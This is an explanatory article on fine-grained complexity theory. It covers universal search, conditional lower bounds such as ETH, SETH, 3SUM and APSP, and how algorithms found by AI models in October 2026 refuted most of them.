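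For a large group of useful problems, a fastest algorithm does exist, up to a constant factor, and people have known how to write it since 1973. Leonid Levin considered problems whose answers a program can check quickly, such as finding the factors of a number or an assignment that satisfies a formula. Levin's universal search runs every possible program at once:

1. It gives each program a fixed share of the computing time. A program that is *ℓ* bits long gets one step in 2^*ℓ*, using an encoding in which the shares add up to no more than the whole.
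2. Whenever a program outputs a proposed answer, the search checks it.
3. The search stops at the first correct answer.

If the fastest program for the problem is *ℓ* bits long and takes *T* steps, universal search finds the answer in at most about 2^*ℓ* times *T* steps, plus 2^*ℓ* times the number of steps needed to check an answer. The factor 2^*ℓ* depends on the program's length but not on the size of the input, so universal search has the best possible growth rate as long as checking takes no longer than solving.

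The factor makes the method useless in practice. A program of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) gets only one of every 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a 302-digit number. If a formula has no solution, the search also never stops unless something else shows that none exists.

When a formula does have a solution, though, Levin's 1973 search was already as fast, up to a constant factor, as the algorithms AI models discovered in October 2026. Nobody could prove this until someone had found one of those algorithms, because working out the search's speed requires knowing how fast the best program on its infinite list runs. If P = NP, the same search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time.

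## Limits that rest on unproved assumptions

Researchers could rarely prove limits for ordinary programs, so they learned to forecast them. *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (Vassilevska Williams, 2016) describes a two-step method. Researchers first pick a key problem that has resisted improvement for decades and assume, without proof, that no algorithm can solve it much faster. They then prove that a much faster algorithm for some other problem would also speed up the key problem.

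### Carrying hardness from one problem to another

A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any instance of A into instances of B, so that an algorithm for B also solves A. For example, 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) reduces to finding three points on a straight line, by replacing each number *a* with the point (*a*, *a*³). Three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on one line. The numbers 1, 2 and −3 give the points (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which lie on a line with slope 7. A program that could find three points on a line among *n* points in *n*^1.9 steps would also solve 3SUM in about *n*^1.9 steps.

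In 1995 Gajentaan and Overmars used reductions from 3SUM to argue that many geometric problems need about *n*² steps. According to *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026), these were among the first limits of this kind and are often the first that students learn about.

If problem A reduces to problem B, a speedup for B also speeds up A, but a speedup for A may not help with B. The chance that someone speeds up B by a given date therefore can't exceed the chance for A, even if forecasters can only guess at both. For example, a forecaster who gives 3SUM a 5 per cent chance of falling below exponent 2 within ten years must give the problem of finding three points on a line at most 5 per cent.

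Reductions that prove problems NP-hard only have to run in polynomial time, so they may enlarge the input. Suppose a reduction turned *n* numbers into *n*^1.5 points. An algorithm for points with exponent 1.9 would then take *n*^2.85 steps, which is worse than the standard *n*² method for 3SUM. A fine-grained reduction has to avoid this. Vassilevska Williams, in *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*, defines it as follows. Let *a*(*n*) and *b*(*n*) be the standard running times for A and B. For every *ε* > 0 there must be a *δ* > 0 and an algorithm for A that takes about *a*(*n*)^(1−*δ*) steps, not counting its calls to an algorithm for B. The sizes *n*₁, …, *n*_q of the inputs in those calls must satisfy

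*b*(*n*₁)^(1−*ε*) + … + *b*(*n*_q)^(1−*ε*) ≤ *a*(*n*)^(1−*δ*).

This means that any reduction in the exponent for B, however small, also reduces the exponent for A.

### Five assumptions and the evidence for them

| Assumption | Problem | Assumed minimum | Best algorithm before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Any NP-hard problem | More than any fixed power of *n* | Exponential for 3-SAT |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | 3-SAT with *n* variables | 2^(*αn*) for some fixed *α* > 0 | About 1.31ⁿ |
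| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) | *k*-SAT, with up to *k* variables per condition | Close to 2ⁿ when *k* is large | 2^(*n* − *cn*/*k*) for a constant *c* |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Three of *n* numbers that add up to zero | Exponent 2 | About *n*²/(log *n*)² |
| All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis | All distances between *n* junctions | Exponent 3 | *n*³/2^(*c*√log *n*) for a constant *c* |

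The evidence for all five was mainly that people had tried for decades to find faster algorithms and failed. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems either all have polynomial algorithms or all lack them. Researchers have since added thousands more, and nobody has found a polynomial algorithm for any of them.

Algorithms for satisfiability had improved, but progress always seemed to stop. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), goes through the known algorithms to explain why people believed ETH and SETH. The simplest one for 3-SAT picks a condition on three variables. Only one of the eight ways to set them violates the condition, so the algorithm tries the other seven and repeats with three fewer variables. This takes about 7^(*n*/3), or 1.91ⁿ, steps.

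Uwe Schöning's algorithm starts from a random assignment. As long as some condition is violated, it picks a violated condition and flips one of its three variables at random. At least one of those variables must differ from its value in a given solution, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of getting closer to that solution. With *n* variables, the algorithm starts again after 3*n* flips, and about (4/3)ⁿ attempts are enough. For 60 variables, that is about 31 million attempts, apart from a smaller factor, compared with about 10¹⁸ possible assignments.

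Later algorithms reduced the base slightly further. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1.

SETH concerns longer conditions. With *k* variables per condition, the base in Schöning's method is 2 − 2/*k*, which is 1.8 for *k* = 10 and 1.98 for *k* = 100. No known algorithm keeps the base below a single fixed number less than 2 for every *k*, and SETH is the assumption that none can.

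The best algorithms for 3SUM and APSP improved on the standard methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. With constants set to 1 and *n* at a million, these factors are about 400 for 3SUM and 22 for APSP. Both hypotheses were consistent with the older theorems about restricted operations, but Fredman's work and the four-number tests for 3SUM had shown that the limits in those theorems can fail when the restrictions are loosened slightly.

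### From satisfiability to orthogonal vectors

The Orthogonal Vectors problem starts with two lists of *N* vectors made up of zeros and ones. The question is whether one can choose a vector from each list so that no position has a 1 in both. Trying every pair takes *N*² comparisons. In 2004 Ryan Williams, in *A new algorithm for optimal constraint satisfaction and its implications*, showed how to turn satisfiability into this problem:

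1. Split the *n* variables into two halves and list all 2^(*n*/2) assignments of each half.
2. For each half-assignment, write a vector with one position per condition. Write 0 if the half-assignment already satisfies the condition and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Look for a vector from each list with no 1 in common. For every condition, at least one of the two half-assignments then satisfies it, so together they satisfy the whole formula.

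*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives an example with three conditions: "*x*₁ or *y*₁", "not *x*₁ or *y*₂", and "*x*₂ or not *y*₁". The *x* variables form one half and the *y* variables form the other. A value of 1 means true and 0 means false.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Vector | *y*₁, *y*₂ | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 0 1 | 0, 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 0 0 | 0, 1 | 1 0 0 |
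| 1, 0 | 0 1 1 | 1, 0 | 0 1 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 1 0 | 1, 1 | 0 0 1 |

The pair *x* = (0, 1) and *y* = (1, 0) gives the vectors 1 0 0 and 0 1 1, which have no position where both are 1, so this assignment satisfies the formula. If *y* is (0, 0) instead, both vectors have a 1 in the first position, because neither half satisfies "*x*₁ or *y*₁". Five of the 16 pairs have no 1 in common, so the formula has five satisfying assignments.

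Each list has *N* = 2^(*n*/2) vectors, so comparing all pairs takes *N*² = 2ⁿ comparisons, as many as trying every assignment. But suppose an algorithm for vectors took only *N*^(2−*ε*) steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the length of the vectors. Satisfiability would then take about

(2^(*n*/2))^(2−*ε*) = 2^((1−*ε*/2)*n*)

steps. For *ε* = 0.1, this is 2^(0.95*n*), or about 1.93ⁿ. Writing out the lists costs far less. The reduction works for conditions of any length, so the base would be 1.93 for every *k*, which contradicts SETH.

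The Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis is the assumption that no such algorithm for vectors exists. The fastest known algorithm, by Abboud, Williams and Yu, takes *N*^(2−1/O(log *c*)) steps for vectors of length *c* log *N*. The exponent is below 2 for any fixed *c* but approaches 2 as *c* grows, much as the base for *k*-SAT approaches 2 as the conditions get longer.

Williams wrote that one could read the reduction as evidence that the vector problem is hard or as a promising route to faster satisfiability algorithms. Nobody has found a reduction in the opposite direction, so, as Vassilevska Williams pointed out, the vector hypothesis could be true even if SETH was false. After SETH was refuted, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) still listed the vector hypothesis as open.

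### How far the limits reached

The limit on edit distance comes from the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk turned each vector into a short string, so that two strings take slightly fewer edits to convert into each other when their vectors have no 1 in the same position. They joined these into two long strings whose edit distance drops below a known threshold only if such a pair exists. As *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) explains, an edit-distance algorithm with an exponent below 2 would refute the hypothesis. SETH no longer supports the *n*² limit, but the limit still follows from the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis, which nobody has refuted.

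The Boston Globe covered the result under the headline "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist". The computer scientist Moshe Vardi criticised both the coverage and the reliance on SETH. In *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016), Piotr Indyk agreed that the headline was poor but noted that the original paper's title included the condition "unless SETH is false". Indyk and most of the people he asked thought SETH was true, though he called this "far from a universal opinion".

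Tree edit distance is the smallest total weight of deletions, insertions and relabellings that turn one tree-shaped structure into another. Biologists use it to compare folded RNA molecules. The standard running time is *n*³, and fine-grained reductions run in both directions between this problem and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). Either both exponents can fall below 3 or neither can, so a forecaster should give the two improvements the same probability. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list many other problems with this two-way link, including finding the second-shortest route between two places. Their faster APSP algorithm led to faster algorithms for all of these problems. By contrast, the assumed limit for finding three points on a line was removed without producing a faster algorithm for that problem.

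Some limits apply to a whole family of problems. Suppose a planner wants to put fire stations in *k* of *n* towns so that every town has a station or borders a town that has one. Trying every choice takes about *n*^*k* steps. Pătraşcu and Williams showed in 2010 that an algorithm with an exponent below *k*, for any *k* of at least 3, would refute SETH. Chukhin notes that such an algorithm would also refute the version of the vector hypothesis for more than two lists.

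*More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2018) names more such limits in pattern matching, time-series analysis and economics. For ETH alone, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) count hundreds, if not thousands, of dependent limits in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

ETH also linked problems in the other direction. Many problems reduce to 3-SAT without much growth in size, so a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential gives similarly fast algorithms for them. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives one example, finding the largest group of junctions with no direct road between any two of them. But for problems whose solution must be connected, the natural translation to 3-SAT needs about *n* log *n* variables. The exponent in OpenAI's running time then grows like *n*√log *n*, so the translation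 gives no speedup.

### Mutual support and a common source

These connections seemed to strengthen the evidence for the APSP hypothesis. If APSP had a much faster algorithm, people working on RNA comparison or second-shortest routes might have found it, so their failures counted as evidence too.

Reductions also connected the hypotheses to one another. The Exact Triangle problem is to decide whether a network with whole-number weights on its connections contains a triangle, meaning three points all connected to each other, whose weights add up to zero. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to it, and all three reduce to a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks. A fast enough algorithm for that problem would refute both hypotheses. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, many researchers came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field.

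If one algorithm can refute several hypotheses, their failures are not independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three hypotheses a 10 per cent chance of failing in the next decade. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent if the failures are independent, but close to 10 per cent if the same undiscovered technique would refute all three.

The failed attempts also relied on the same techniques. Before 2026, Vassilevska Williams had asked whether hard problems might be hard "for the same reason", with one missing technique that would speed up all of them. Some failures were also closer to success than they looked. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried and failed to adapt fast matrix multiplication to the sparse triangle problem, using algebraic identities from 1990 and others. The algorithm that Claude found uses a related approach with an identity from 1981.

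One good reason to think that SETH had separate support was that a short proof can show that a 3SUM instance has no solution, and a program can check that proof in about *n*^1.5 steps. The proof consists of a suitable prime number and a list of the relatively few triples whose sums are multiples of it. The program quickly counts all such triples by multiplying polynomials, which confirms that the list is complete, and then checks that none of the sums is zero.

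APSP has a similar shortcut, but nobody knew a deterministic one for satisfiability. In 2016 Marco Carmosino and five co-authors showed that if none exists, there is no deterministic fine-grained reduction from satisfiability or Orthogonal Vectors to 3SUM or APSP. Vassilevska Williams found the premise that none exists "ridiculously unbelievable". Even if true, it would rule out only a direct link between the problems, and the same new methods or researchers could still solve both.

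That is roughly what happened in October 2026, when AI models found separate algorithms that refuted the two groups of hypotheses. Fischer (2026) notes in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* that the algorithms behind the recent refutations were all algebraic. Fischer sees such hypotheses as markers of the current frontier, which show researchers what to try to refute first. A forecaster can therefore use a conditional limit to predict which speedups will arrive together, even when the limit itself is doubtful.

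### Weaker and stronger versions

A hypothesis weaker than ETH is safer to assume but gives weaker limits. Stearns and Hunt proposed one in 1990, and Brunner and colleagues proved it equivalent to the assumption that no 3-SAT algorithm takes 2^(*n*^(1−*δ*)) steps for any fixed *δ* > 0. The October algorithms don't refute this hypothesis, because they reduce the exponent *n* only by a factor of about √log *n*, which grows more slowly than any power of *n*.

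In a 2015 talk, Ryan Williams described a hypothesis even stronger than SETH, that no algorithm for *k*-SAT could reduce the exponent from *n* by more than a constant times *n*/*k*. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, explain that it came from the coincidence that backtracking, local search and a method based on polynomials all reduced the exponent to about *n* − *cn*/*k*, with different constants *c*.

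Vyas and Williams refuted the Super-Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis for random formulas, using an algorithm from the late 1990s. The algorithm sets the variables in random order. If a variable is the only unset one in a condition that is still unsatisfied, the algorithm gives it the value that satisfies the condition, which saves a guess. Otherwise it picks a value at random. If the finished assignment fails, the algorithm starts again.

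In the worst case, only one condition may be able to force a variable. The variable comes last among that condition's *k* variables with probability 1/*k*, so the algorithm saves about *n*/*k* guesses. But random formulas are often thought to be hardest when they have just enough conditions to make a solution unlikely. At that point, about 0.7*k* conditions can force each variable. The variable comes last in at least one of them with probability roughly (log *k*)/*k*, so the algorithm saves more guesses than the hypothesis allowed.

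The result didn't refute the hypothesis for all formulas, because other researchers had already built formulas on which this algorithm saves only about *n*/*k*. It didn't contradict SETH either, because the base still approaches 2 as *k* grows. With constants set to 1 and *k* = 100, the larger saving lowers the base from 1.99 to 1.94.

But the result gave reason to be cautious about the evidence. Three different methods had stalled at the same point, yet it took about 20 years for anyone to prove that an existing algorithm could get past it on random formulas. By 2024 Ryan Williams thought the super-strong hypothesis was probably false, according to the lecture notes by Vassilevska Williams and Williams. The October 2026 algorithms refuted it for all formulas, along with SETH and ETH.

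## How the main assumptions failed in October 2026

Between 5 and 26 October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), its strong version (SETH), the 3SUM hypothesis and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis. Of the five assumptions behind most conditional limits, only P ≠ NP was not refuted. One algorithm from Anthropic's model Claude broke the limits on both 3SUM and APSP, and new algorithms for 3-SAT followed three weeks later.

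### Computing only the wanted entries

*Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) dates the 3SUM and APSP paper to 5 October. Anthropic had offered Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams compensation to write up Claude's discovery. The two then simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

The algorithm computes selected entries of the product of two matrices, X and Y. X has *N* rows and only *D* columns, and Y has *D* rows and *N* columns. Both are thin, but their product has *N*² entries. Each entry is the result of multiplying a row of X and a column of Y position by position and adding up the *D* results. At most *N*²/√*D* of the entries are needed.

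Calculating each wanted entry separately takes *D* steps per entry, or *N*²√*D* in total. A fast method for the whole product takes slightly more than *N*² steps, and it needs at least *N*² because it has to write down *N*² entries. Claude's algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps when *D* is at most *N*^(1/18), which is less than one step per entry of the full product.

It builds on the recursive way of multiplying matrices that Volker Strassen introduced in 1969. Strassen found an identity that multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it to blocks of a large matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, produces a tree of smaller and smaller tasks that ends in single multiplications, the leaves. Claude's algorithm uses an identity that Schönhage published in 1981, which computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. It works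 as follows:

1. Cut X and Y into blocks and calculate the sums that the leaves will need. Each sum uses X alone or Y alone, so the algorithm calculates it once per block and reuses it whenever that block meets another.
2. Go down the tree, but follow a branch only if it leads to a wanted entry.
3. Combine the results from the leaves into the wanted entries.

The algorithm can skip a leaf only if it contributes to no wanted entry, and most leaves contribute to many entries, so skipping branches might have saved almost nothing. Alman and Vassilevska Williams sorted the leaves by how often the path to each one picks the first or the second of Schönhage's two products. Relatively few leaves have paths that often pick one of the products, while leaves whose paths often pick the other are shared by many entries, so one visit serves many wanted entries. By balancing these two effects, they proved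 that the wanted entries need only about *N*²/*D*^(1/18) leaves.

The condition on *D* keeps the gain small. When *N* is 69 billion, *D* can be at most 4, and the algorithm takes about 8 per cent fewer than *N*² steps, ignoring constants.

### Old reductions as new algorithms

A matrix product can count triangles. Suppose a network has *N* points on the left, *N* on the right and *D* in the middle. The matrix X uses ones and zeros to record which left points connect to which middle points, and Y does the same for middle and right points. If a left point has the row 1 0 1 1 and a right point has the column 1 1 0 1, the corresponding entry of the product is 2, because two middle points connect to both. If the left and right points are also directly connected, they belong to two triangles. The wanted entries are therefore those for pairs of left and right points with a direct connection.

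Researchers had already reduced 3SUM and APSP to the Exact Triangle problem, and Exact Triangle to counting or detecting triangles in unweighted networks, to show that the triangle problems are hard. MIT's lecture notes *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle* (2024) present reductions of this kind as evidence of hardness. But a reduction from 3SUM to a triangle problem also gives a way to solve 3SUM with a triangle algorithm. After Claude found a fast triangle algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams only had to change the reductions slightly, so that one of the three groups of points was much smaller than the others.

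The result is an algorithm for 3SUM that takes *n*^1.9992 steps and one for APSP that takes *n*^2.9995. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM algorithm takes about 1.7 per cent fewer steps than the standard *n*² method, ignoring constants. For APSP with a billion junctions, the saving is about 1 per cent. The list would need 2^1250 numbers for the new 3SUM algorithm to halve the number of steps.

Before October, older algorithms had already improved on the standard method by a factor of about (log *n*)², which is roughly 900 for a billion numbers. The constants are enormous, but even if they were all 1, the new algorithm would overtake those older ones only when *n* had more than 11,000 digits.

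The reductions gave similar gains for many other problems. One is to find, for each road on the shortest route between two towns, the best detour if that road closes. Another is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit *t*, which can now be solved in time about *n* + *t*^(2−*δ*) for some small *δ* > 0. Even APSP on maps where all roads have the same length got faster. Uri Zwick's 2002 algorithm for that problem takes at most about *n*^2.5275 steps, and until October that bound had improved only through faster matrix multiplication.

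### 3SUM without matrix multiplication

Simpler versions appeared within weeks. Karingula and Lovett, with help from swarms of AI agents, cut the explanation of the matrix algorithm from about 18 pages to seven. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (2026), Chan, Itakura and colleagues then solved 3SUM for whole numbers in about five pages, without multiplying matrices.

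They use the version of 3SUM that asks whether a number *a* from one list and *b* from another add up to some *c* from a third. Adding two binary numbers is easy when they have no 1 in the same position, because nothing carries. For example, 101 (five) plus 010 (two) is 111 (seven), and the ones in the sum are simply the ones of both numbers together. The algorithm relies on this:

1. Scramble the numbers by multiplying them by a random factor, adding random offsets and taking remainders modulo a prime. The offsets are chosen so that if *a* + *b* = *c*, the scrambled numbers add up in the same way, apart from multiples of the prime.
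2. Treat each scrambled number as the set of positions where it has a 1. Keep only the *a* and *b* whose sets have exactly *t* positions, and the *c* whose sets have 2*t*.
3. For each remaining *c*, count the pairs of *a* and *b* whose sets don't overlap and together make up the set of *c*. A second calculation on the same pairs removes false matches.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, so that any true solution is likely to meet these conditions at least once.

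The saving comes from step 3. The count for a large set can be found by adding and subtracting counts for its subsets. The algorithm does this once for all small sets. For each *c*, it then continues only through the larger subsets of *c*'s own set. With suitable settings, this takes fewer than 2^*t* steps. Each *c* takes part in only about *n*/2^*t* rounds, so it needs fewer than *n* steps in total, and all *n* values of *c* together need fewer than *n*².

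The simpler method also works beyond 3SUM. The *k*-SUM problem is to decide whether *k* of the given numbers add up to zero, and the running time of its standard algorithm has exponent *k*/2, rounded up. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left every *k* above 3 open. Six weeks later, Chan and colleagues lowered the exponent for every odd *k*, starting with 5SUM, where it had been 3. Nobody has lowered it for 4SUM or any other even *k*.

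### Counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula

Before October, the fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386*n*). According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, Scheder set this record in 2021, and Jiang and Cai refined it in 2026. ETH allowed the 0.386 to fall further but assumed that it could not get arbitrarily close to zero.

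OpenAI released its algorithm on 26 October, and Anthropic released a different one the same month. Both take 2^(O(*n*/√log *n*)) steps when the number of conditions is at most proportional to *n*. For formulas with more conditions, the exponent has an extra factor of log log *n*. Either way, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, so ETH is false. The algorithms also work for conditions with up to *k* variables, for any fixed *k*, so SETH is false too. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the version of OpenAI's proof that Lean checked has a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

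Both algorithms count all the satisfying assignments. Counting is at least as hard as finding one, but an algorithm can count the solutions separately for groups of variables that share no conditions, then multiply the results. If 100 variables split into two such groups of 50, this takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their conditions connect variables all over the formula.

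OpenAI's main method avoids this by changing the formula. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method with a formula that has three variables and two conditions, "*x*₁ or *x*₂" and "*x*₂ or *x*₃". The conditions share *x*₂, and five of the eight assignments satisfy both.

1. Write each condition as a score that is 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores and adding up the products over all assignments gives the number of solutions, 5.
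2. In the second condition only, replace *x*₂ with the mixture (1 − *T*)*x*₂ + *Tx*₃, where *T* is an adjustable number. The total then becomes 5 − 2*T*.
3. Set *T* to 1. The second condition now reads "*x*₃ or *x*₃", so the formula splits. The first condition has three solutions and the second has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3.
4. Calculate the slope at *T* = 1, which is −2. Following the line back to *T* = 0 gives 5, the number of solutions of the original formula.

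For a larger formula, the total is a more complicated polynomial in *T*. The algorithm calculates its value and several derivatives at each of several settings where the formula splits, then uses these to work out the value at *T* = 0. No setting cuts all the connections, so conditions can still depend on a few summaries of other groups, such as the number of true variables in a group. The algorithm must try every combination of these summaries.

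The number of groups determines the running time. Using more groups leaves fewer variables in each but requires more summaries or derivatives. OpenAI's construction keeps their number manageable as long as the number of groups grows no faster than about √log *n*, apart from a smaller factor. Each group then has about *n*/√log *n* variables, and the algorithm tries every assignment to those variables. A second method in OpenAI's paper, which combines small tables along a network, removes the smaller factor.

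Anthropic's algorithm also works with tables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes the central problem as a network of *K* nodes in which each pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table with one number for every setting of its bits. The task is to take every setting in which the nodes agree on their shared bits, multiply the corresponding numbers from all the tables, and add up the products.

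The sum 1 − *x* − *y* + 2*xy* tests whether two bits, *x* and *y*, agree. It equals 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The algorithm uses more compact identities that cover many tests together. Each term in the resulting sum takes little computation when calculated in an order that suits it. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

The √log *n* comes from the recursion. Each level squares the number of nodes, *K*, that the algorithm can handle and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. Going from 16 nodes to 256 and then to 65,536 therefore halves the exponent, while log₂ *K* goes from 4 to 8 to 16. The exponent is thus inversely proportional to √log *K*, and because *K* can grow like a power of *n*, √log *K* can grow in proportion to √log *n*.

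Neither algorithm is usable, since the proved bounds beat older methods only for formulas too large for any computer to store.

### Limits that fell and limits that lost their support

A problem that reduces to 3-SAT without growing much now has a faster algorithm. If 3-SAT reduces to the problem instead, there is one less reason to believe the limit on how fast the problem can be solved, but the limit may still hold. The same applies to reductions to and from 3SUM and APSP.

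| Problem | Earlier limit | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set (the largest group of junctions with no direct road between any two) | Exponential in *n* | A faster algorithm exists |
| Tree edit distance | Exponent 3 | A faster algorithm exists |
| Three points on a line | Exponent 2 | No faster algorithm, but 3SUM no longer supports the limit |
| Edit distance between strings | Exponent 2 | Still follows from the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis |
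| 4SUM | Exponent 2 | Nobody has refuted the limit |

The faster algorithms for satisfiability extend well beyond 3-SAT. With a small change to Anthropic's method, Majdoddin counts how many assignments satisfy exactly *j* conditions, for every *j*. This also solves the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible, and refutes Alman and Vassilevska Williams's hypothesis about it, though only for formulas whose number of conditions is proportional to *n*. Strassle and Subercaseaux settled Richard Lipton's conjecture that an ordinary program can simulate *t* steps of guessing in 2^(*εt*) steps for every *ε* > 0. The usual translation to 3-SAT would not have worked because it produces about *t* log *t* variables, which would make the new algorithm slower than trying every sequence of guesses.

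The same growth in size protects problems whose solution must be connected. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* adds a problem whose solution can be disconnected. The task is to choose junctions on a map so that every junction has a chosen neighbour and the chosen junctions can be split into pairs, each joined by a road. Recording the pairs also takes about *n* log *n* variables.

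Some limits lost their support even though no one found a faster algorithm for the problem. These include the limits for geometric problems based on 3SUM, and limits on how fast the inverse of a matrix can be updated as its entries change. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the assumptions behind the limits for the methods that answer queries fastest, and wrote that those methods no longer have a believable conditional lower bound. The main limits for this task rest on a range of matrix sizes that their algorithm doesn't reach.

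Orthogonal Vectors is the most important problem that the new algorithms don't speed up. Williams's reduction runs only from satisfiability to Orthogonal Vectors, so a faster algorithm for satisfiability doesn't give a faster one for Orthogonal Vectors. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also found no way to apply their triangle algorithm to the problem.

Satisfiability still gives the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis some support. Brunner and colleagues point to an older assumption that no algorithm solves formulas with *m* conditions of any length in 2^((1−*ε*)*n*) steps times a polynomial in *m*, for any *ε* > 0. The October algorithms don't refute this assumption, because their exponents grow with the length *k* of the conditions. In Anthropic's bound, the exponent is proportional to *k*², so the saving disappears once *k* grows as fast as the fourth root of log *n*. Williams's reduction works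 for conditions of any length, so the assumption implies the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis and therefore the *n*² limit on edit distance.

### Replacing ETH with weaker assumptions

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker assumption from 1990, Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). SH rules out algorithms that take 2^(*L*^(1−*ε*)) steps on formulas of length *L*, for any fixed *ε* > 0. The equivalent statement for 3-SAT, with the number of variables *n* in place of *L*, is called Weak ETH. The proof of equivalence splits a formula with many conditions into sparser formulas, few enough that solving them all still leaves a fixed-power saving in the exponent.

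Researchers can keep most of their reductions and adjust the conclusions. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size *s* into an instance of size *s*^*b*, SH rules out any algorithm that takes 2^(*N*^(1/*b*−*ε*)) steps on instances of size *N*. The table shows how some limits change. Here o(*n*) means any quantity that grows more slowly than *n*, and the limits under SH hold for every fixed *ε* > 0.

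| Problem | Running time that ETH ruled out | Running time that SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set with *n* junctions | 2^(o(*n*)) | 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) |
| A round trip that visits each of *n* junctions once, on a map where roads don't cross | 2^(o(√*n*)) | 2^(*n*^(½−*ε*)) |
| *k*×*k* Clique | 2^(o(*k* log *k*)) | 2^(*k*^(1−*ε*)) |

On paper the exponents hardly change, but SH allows an algorithm to divide the exponent by any power of log *n*. For a million variables, (log *n*)⁴ is about 160,000, so with constants set to 1, a future algorithm could reduce the exponent from a million to about 6 without contradicting SH. SH therefore puts no useful cap on speedups at that size. ETH had a similar weakness because it never specified what fraction of *n* had to stay in the exponent, but it did rule out savings that kept growing with *n*.

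The last row of the table shows a limit that followed from ETH but does not follow from SH. In *k*×*k* Clique, the points of a network form a grid with *k* rows and *k* columns, and the task is to pick one point from each row so that all the chosen points are connected to one another. Trying every choice takes *k*^*k* steps, which is 2^(*k* log *k*). ETH implied that this exponent was the best possible. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^*k* steps, because it is too coarse to separate an exponent of *k* log *k* from one of *k*. Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming the old limit on *k*×*k* Clique directly and deriving others from it. The October algorithms are known to beat this limit only in special cases where few pairs of rows contain unconnected points.

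Another replacement is FPT ≠ W[1], an assumption about the ordinary Clique problem, which is to find *k* points in a network of *n* that are all connected to one another. Trying every group of *k* points takes about *n*^*k* steps. The assumption is that no algorithm solves the problem in F(*k*) · *n*^*c* steps, where F is any computable function and *c* is a fixed number, so the power of *n* must keep growing with *k*. Szeider's assumption implies this one, so this one is safer.

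FPT ≠ W[1] looks too weak to give exact exponents, since it doesn't specify how fast the power of *n* must grow. But Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, shows that it often can:

1. Take a problem whose difficulty depends on a number *p*, such as treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. Suppose an algorithm solves it in 2^(o(*p*)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor.
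2. Find a reduction from Clique that produces instances with *p* at most *g*(*k*) · log₂ *n*, where *g* depends only on *k*.
3. Once *p* is large enough, the algorithm's exponent is at most *p*/*g*(*k*), which is at most log₂ *n*. The exponential factor is then no more than *n*.
4. For smaller *p*, the exponential factor depends only on *k*.
5. Together these give an algorithm for Clique with F(*k*) · *n*^*c* steps, which contradicts the assumption.

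The argument works only if one can compute how large *p* has to be in step 3. Molter lists several limits that, with this small restriction, keep the exponent they had under ETH, including the one for Independent Set on networks of a given treewidth. The assumption still implies that satisfiability needs exponential time when conditions may have any length, even though 3-SAT doesn't need it.

It's too early to say how long these replacements will last. Majdoddin proved that one large class of algorithms built like Anthropic's can't save a fixed power of *n* in the exponent, which is what refuting SH would require. But the class leaves out some ways of combining the tables, and bounds on restricted methods have often been poor guides to what other methods can do. Brunner and colleagues have already set out what researchers could assume if SH also fails, starting with the assumption that the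 exponent is at least some fixed power of the formula's length. The last case they consider is P = NP.

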